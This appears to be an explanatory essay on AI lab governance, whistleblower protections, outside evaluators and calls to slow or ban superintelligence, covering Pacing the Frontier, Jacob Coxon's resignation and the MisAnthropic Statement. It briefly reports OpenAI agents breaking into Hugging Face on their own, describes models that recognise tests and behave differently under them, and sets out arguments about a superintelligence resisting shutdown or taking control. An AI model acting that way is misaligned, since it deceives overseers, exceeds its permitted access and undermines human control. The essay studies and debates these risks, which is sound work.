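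Transluce has a smaller project that lasts six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive its full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access directly to the committee. However, it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), it can speak only to researchers OpenAI approved in advance.

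Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards yet exist. Balesni said that in his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised so much, and nobody had a good answer.

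Anthropic chose a more open rule in its October agreement with METR, under which its employees should share information with METR's staff unless it falls into an excluded category. One of those categories is model architectures, which Anthropic says carry a high risk of leaking. An Anthropic employee with the same worry as Balesni could therefore discuss a great deal with METR, but not the architecture that caused the worry.

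Under SB 53, a covered employee at either company can take a protected concern about such a design to the attorney general, regardless of any contract. The attorney general's office probably has less technical expertise than METR.

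## Is fixing the companies enough?

Better-run companies would probably prevent many of the accidents that AI can cause now. But they might still be unable to control AI far more capable than people. A company that slowed down to be careful could also fall behind competitors that did not. By the autumn of 2026, many insiders, and some of their chief executives, wanted the whole industry to slow down.

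The case for reforming the companies rests on four premises:

- Serious harm would come from conduct that the companies could correct.
- Insiders see this conduct early.
- Their warnings reach someone with power.
- That person or institution acts.

Whistleblower protections mainly help a warning travel. They cannot make a danger correctable, and they cannot force anyone to respond to it.

### Testing the premises

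The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that correctable conduct can cause harm. Employees had already warned OpenAI's executives that the company's monitoring was poor, and the company later improved it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which he runs. But a fault that every lab shares may still be correctable, since every lab could isolate its tests better.

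Better conduct by the companies may not be enough for more capable systems. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks the risk from present models is low but puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. If Hubinger is right, a company could cause the worst harm even if it did everything it knew how to do to prevent it.

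Insiders often see problems early, as the warnings at OpenAI show. But they rely heavily on tests, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" in an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test could mislead the insiders who are supposed to give the warning.

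Getting a warning to someone powerful is now the easiest part, at least if the warning contains no secrets. Coxon's resignation posts had more than 115 million views within about a day. It is still harder for an employee with a confidential test result, who depends on the channels and laws that reformers have fought for.

The argument is weakest on whether anyone will act on the warnings. The monitoring warnings at OpenAI had little effect. Donald Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump refused and China's Global Times described the idea as an attempt to hold China back.

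*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the White House has since agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and has encouraged labs to admit outside evaluators. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would suspend AI development until the country had a federal regulator. Neither the hotline nor the bill gives an official the power to stop a dangerous training run today.

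### Why some critics want a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue against relying on careful companies in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say developers grow modern AI rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, but the developers don't learn what goals it has acquired. The model could behave as the developers wish during training and pursue something else once it had enough power.

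A superintelligence with the wrong goals would want energy, materials and freedom from interference, and it could take them even if it did not hate people. Engineers normally make a technology safe by studying its failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first failure of this kind would leave nobody to study it. Daniel Kokotajlo similarly told Pfeiffer and Jingnan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, that a loss of control "cannot be recovered from" once AI has enough control over data centres, factories and weapons.

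Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can control a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, though they do not claim that it will always be impossible. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. He argues that people cannot fully predict or explain the decisions of a system more intelligent than themselves, that nobody has shown such a system to be controllable, and that its builders bear the burden of proof.

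Yampolskiy makes a stronger case that the burden of proof lies with those who say superintelligence can be controlled than that control is impossible. A beginner cannot predict a chess program's moves but can still switch the program off, so control does not always require prediction. His best reply is that a superintelligence, unlike a chess program, would foresee the attempt to switch it off and prepare for it. Whether developers could build a system that would accept being switched off is an open research question that good company governance cannot settle.

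These authors want a ban because caution alone would only delay the disaster. If a careful lab spent an extra year on tests that could not reveal the problem, it would release the same dangerous system a year later. If it gave up, another lab could build the system. A ban would therefore have to cover every country able to train such a model.

The institute's proposed treaty would have the United States and China gather AI chips into declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary, calls this tyranny. The word is loaded, but governments would need intrusive powers to enforce a worldwide ban, and some would probably abuse them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept these drawbacks because they think everyone will die otherwise. Someone who puts the risk of that at 1 per cent might reasonably reject them.

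Other campaigners believe that a well-regarded lab makes matters worse. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, argues that Anthropic has popularised the idea that superintelligence can be safe if the right people build it. She writes in *Anthropic delenda est*, "We don't know that. They don't know that." The commentator Liron Shapira calls this "tractability washing", meaning that Anthropic makes the problem look solvable and so makes it acceptable for anybody to build AI.

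Shapira made that remark in a debate with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Miles agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence, but thought Anthropic was well placed to work on the safety problem. Their disagreement depends largely on whether other companies would have raced just as fast without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

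### What a ban would need from insiders

Even if no company can control superintelligence, honest disclosure would still be useful. Governments are unlikely to ban something so valuable without strong evidence that it is dangerous, and the labs hold much of that evidence. To decide which systems a ban should cover, governments would also need to know what current systems can do.

Disclosure has already changed at least one powerful person's mind. Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense to him in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026 he supported a slowdown, because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He linked to METR's investigation of the attack, which depended on OpenAI's internal records. He thought a more capable swarm of agents that was no better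 aligned might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

A ban would also need enforcement. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre, but they might not learn that researchers had found a way to train a dangerous model with far fewer chips unless an employee told them. That employee would need at least the protections that reformers want for someone who reports a skipped safety test, and probably stronger ones, because exposing a secret project could end the employer's business.

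This reply assumes that the danger becomes visible while people can still act. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first serious failure is also the last, there may be no dramatic incident to report beforehand. Insiders would have to persuade governments with early signs, such as a model that hides its reasoning or behaves differently under test, and officials can always find a less alarming explanation for those.

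### Why a careful company may not slow down alone

Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced models, said developers continue despite the risk of human extinction because they have commercial incentives and believe they are racing against less responsible developers. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down", TheWrap reports. If he is right about why developers continue, managers who shared their employees' fears might still keep going.

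Anthropic, for example, promised in 2023 to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, but dropped the promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026). The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate and the industry would become less safe.

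Anthropic already had some of the institutions that reformers want. It is a public benefit corporation, and an independent trust can elect a majority of its board even now that it has gone public, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Those arrangements did not preserve the promise. The company's reasoning may be sound, but every lab can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

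Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practice. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment effect but considers Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate. He thinks rivals who copy Anthropic learn to race towards superintelligence with better but still insufficient precautions.

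A single company can manage a short delay, as OpenAI showed when it halted some training for two weeks in August 2026. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. A law could make that longer delay easier by binding every lab in the country at once. SB 53's reporting duties already have this advantage over any company's voluntary policy. But SB 53 does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, and no American law can control the pace of development in China.

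### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,171 signatories. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They argued that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown.

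The researchers made one request: that Washington support international work on tools, both technical methods and rules, for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Shivam points out in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that they did not ask for a pause or for slower work on today's models. They also left open what the tools would be, when they should be used and who would decide.

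Some news reports made the request sound stronger than it was. Gold began her CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Many of them may want that. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", but he was explaining his own reasons for signing. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

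The statement's signatories, unlike those of the 2024 right-to-warn letter, included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's founders. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it publicly. An employee who signed it therefore risked much less than the four OpenAI staff who signed the 2024 letter anonymously. The earlier signatories asked companies for protection, while these asked a government to solve a problem that their own chief executives said they could not solve alone. But a statement that so many competing companies can accept is likely to be vague about what any of them must give up.

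Amodei made more specific proposals in September, though he did not propose that anyone stop training models. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Outside evaluators matter because a lab will not trust a rival's promise to slow down unless someone can check it. Amodei conceded that some agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

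Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all expressed support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. A company in that position gains if everyone slows down together, because it keeps its lead. That is a good reason for someone other than the labs to set the pace, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe.

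### What did Jacob Coxon think was wrong?

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because he considered it more cautious, and left after four months. He told Mills that he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would vest, so he no longer stood to gain if the company's valuation rose. He still owned OpenAI equity.

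His posts on 8 September began by saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His criticism of OpenAI partly fits the competence diagnosis, because he said many people there had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation. But he said people at Anthropic understood the stakes well and thought they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes the posts at length.

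In his interviews, Coxon seems to see competition as the main problem. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The Straits Times reports that he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but believed no company could responsibly develop AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

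He does not seem to think the problem is impossible to solve. He objected to training a superintelligent model "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", which suggests he thought such an understanding might one day be possible. He was also optimistic about coordination, and thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more viable. He mentioned a temporary ban on improving capabilities only as one of the costly steps that might be needed to prevent a global race. The Associated Press later described him as calling for a pause, which makes his position sound firmer than it was.

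Coxon's reaction to Amodei's essay supports this reading. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) quotes him as calling the essay "a substantial step" towards the slowdown he wanted. He would be unlikely to welcome a plan to keep building superintelligence, only more slowly, if he thought it was uncontrollable.

In response to Coxon, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy as a guide to when it should slow down. But seven months earlier, Anthropic had removed the policy's promise to pause.

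Amodei was more conciliatory. He said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the software blog *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The blog concludes that the two men never disagreed about the facts. That is mostly right, and it explains why whistleblower law offers so little to someone like Coxon. The law helps employees reveal what a company is hiding, but Anthropic had already admitted the danger and decided to carry on.

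### The statement calling Anthropic unsafe

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", as The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that at least 80 prominent people had signed by then, and more than 1,000 people by 24 November.

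The charges are mainly about conduct. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists the abandoned promise to pause and the center's allegation that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Critics also objected to Anthropic's share prospectus, which described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, accused the company of warning about this process in public while boasting of it to investors in private. But the prospectus was also public, since Anthropic filed it with the SEC.

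The signatories included Oliver Hart, the economist who had signed the 2025 letter against OpenAI's restructuring. They also included Nate Soares, who wants a ban, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster. People with such different views can agree that a company has broken its word without agreeing on what would make AI safe, so the statement is poor evidence for any particular remedy.

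It is also not a technical assessment of Anthropic's models, as Exame notes. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR had questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk report the month before but still judged the risk to be low. A company can sell fairly safe models today while helping to create a more dangerous situation later, which is roughly what the signatories accused Anthropic of.

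Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, and it does not appear to have answered the statement directly since. Amodei's second essay on pacing, also from November, comes closest to a reply. He argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make those risks "very small". He wants laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with a speed limit on self-improvement and wider measures to pace development. But he considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and the world would lose AI's benefits.

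This is the competence diagnosis with a slowdown added. Mowshowitz calls it the "operational excellence" theory and accepts that it contains important truth, since safeguards do solve most of the problems with today's systems. He fairly objects that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that the same approach will work for superintelligence. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. But outsiders cannot check what Anthropic believes, and the company has given up the published commitment from which they could have known when to expect it to stop.

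### Are the extinction warnings overstated?

Some critics think the argument about superintelligence distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers such as the military use of AI, which already helps to kill people. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has said that Anthropic's safety policy always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on present failures, such as ordinary chatbot errors. AI Now Institute's *AI Company Anthropic Amends Core Safety Principle Amid Growing Competition in Sector* notes that criminals have used Claude for fraud and to steal Mexican government data.

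If they are right about priorities, the case for institutional reform is stronger. A company can correct a chatbot's errors or refuse a military contract, and regulators know how to investigate fraud. David Robinson complained about OpenAI's safety culture even though Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes him as not especially worried about human extinction. Reform could be worthwhile for these reasons even if superintelligence never arrives.

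Others suspect the motives behind the warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that suited it. Companies may well benefit from making their products sound powerful or from writing their own rules, but that doesn't explain why Coxon left before his equity vested, or why Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. Albergotti thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere and offered a better reason for doubt. He said AI still failed at simple tasks and would need human supervision for the foreseeable future, but hundreds of OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company on their own.

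Insiders can be sincere about the risk and still misjudge it. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal judgement, and Coxon's claim that AI developers fear extinction is evidence of what they believe. Marks says more senior employees tend to be more worried. They may know more, but people who were already worried may also have been more likely to join Anthropic and stay. Nobody has a tested method for estimating the risk, which is a problem for anyone who calls it negligible or high.

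### Do the people behind the 2024 letter now want more?

The three famous researchers who endorsed the right-to-warn letter, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have since backed calls for a conditional halt to superintelligence development. Bengio and Hinton signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a conditional ban, CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* reports. In March 2026 Bengio and Russell backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of 34 principles from a coalition of unions, churches, conservatives and progressives, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. One of its demands is to halt the race to superintelligence on similar conditions, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

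Bengio, Hinton and Russell, however, were not among the thirteen insiders who signed the letter. Of those thirteen, Kokotajlo has moved most visibly from company policy to the future of the technology. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how superintelligence might arrive. In July 2026 he and his co-authors followed it with *Plan A*, which Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2* describes as a positive vision of what they think people should do next. Three months after signing the letter, William Saunders asked the Senate for compulsory outside testing, which would regulate the labs without stopping them. The other signatories do not necessarily all want a ban now.

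Jan Leike and Chris Olah, both now at Anthropic, did not sign the letter, but their positions changed in a similar way. In September 2024, when the debate was about which safety rules a lab should follow, they supported California's SB 1047. In July 2026, they and Anthropic's chief executive signed *Pacing the Frontier*.
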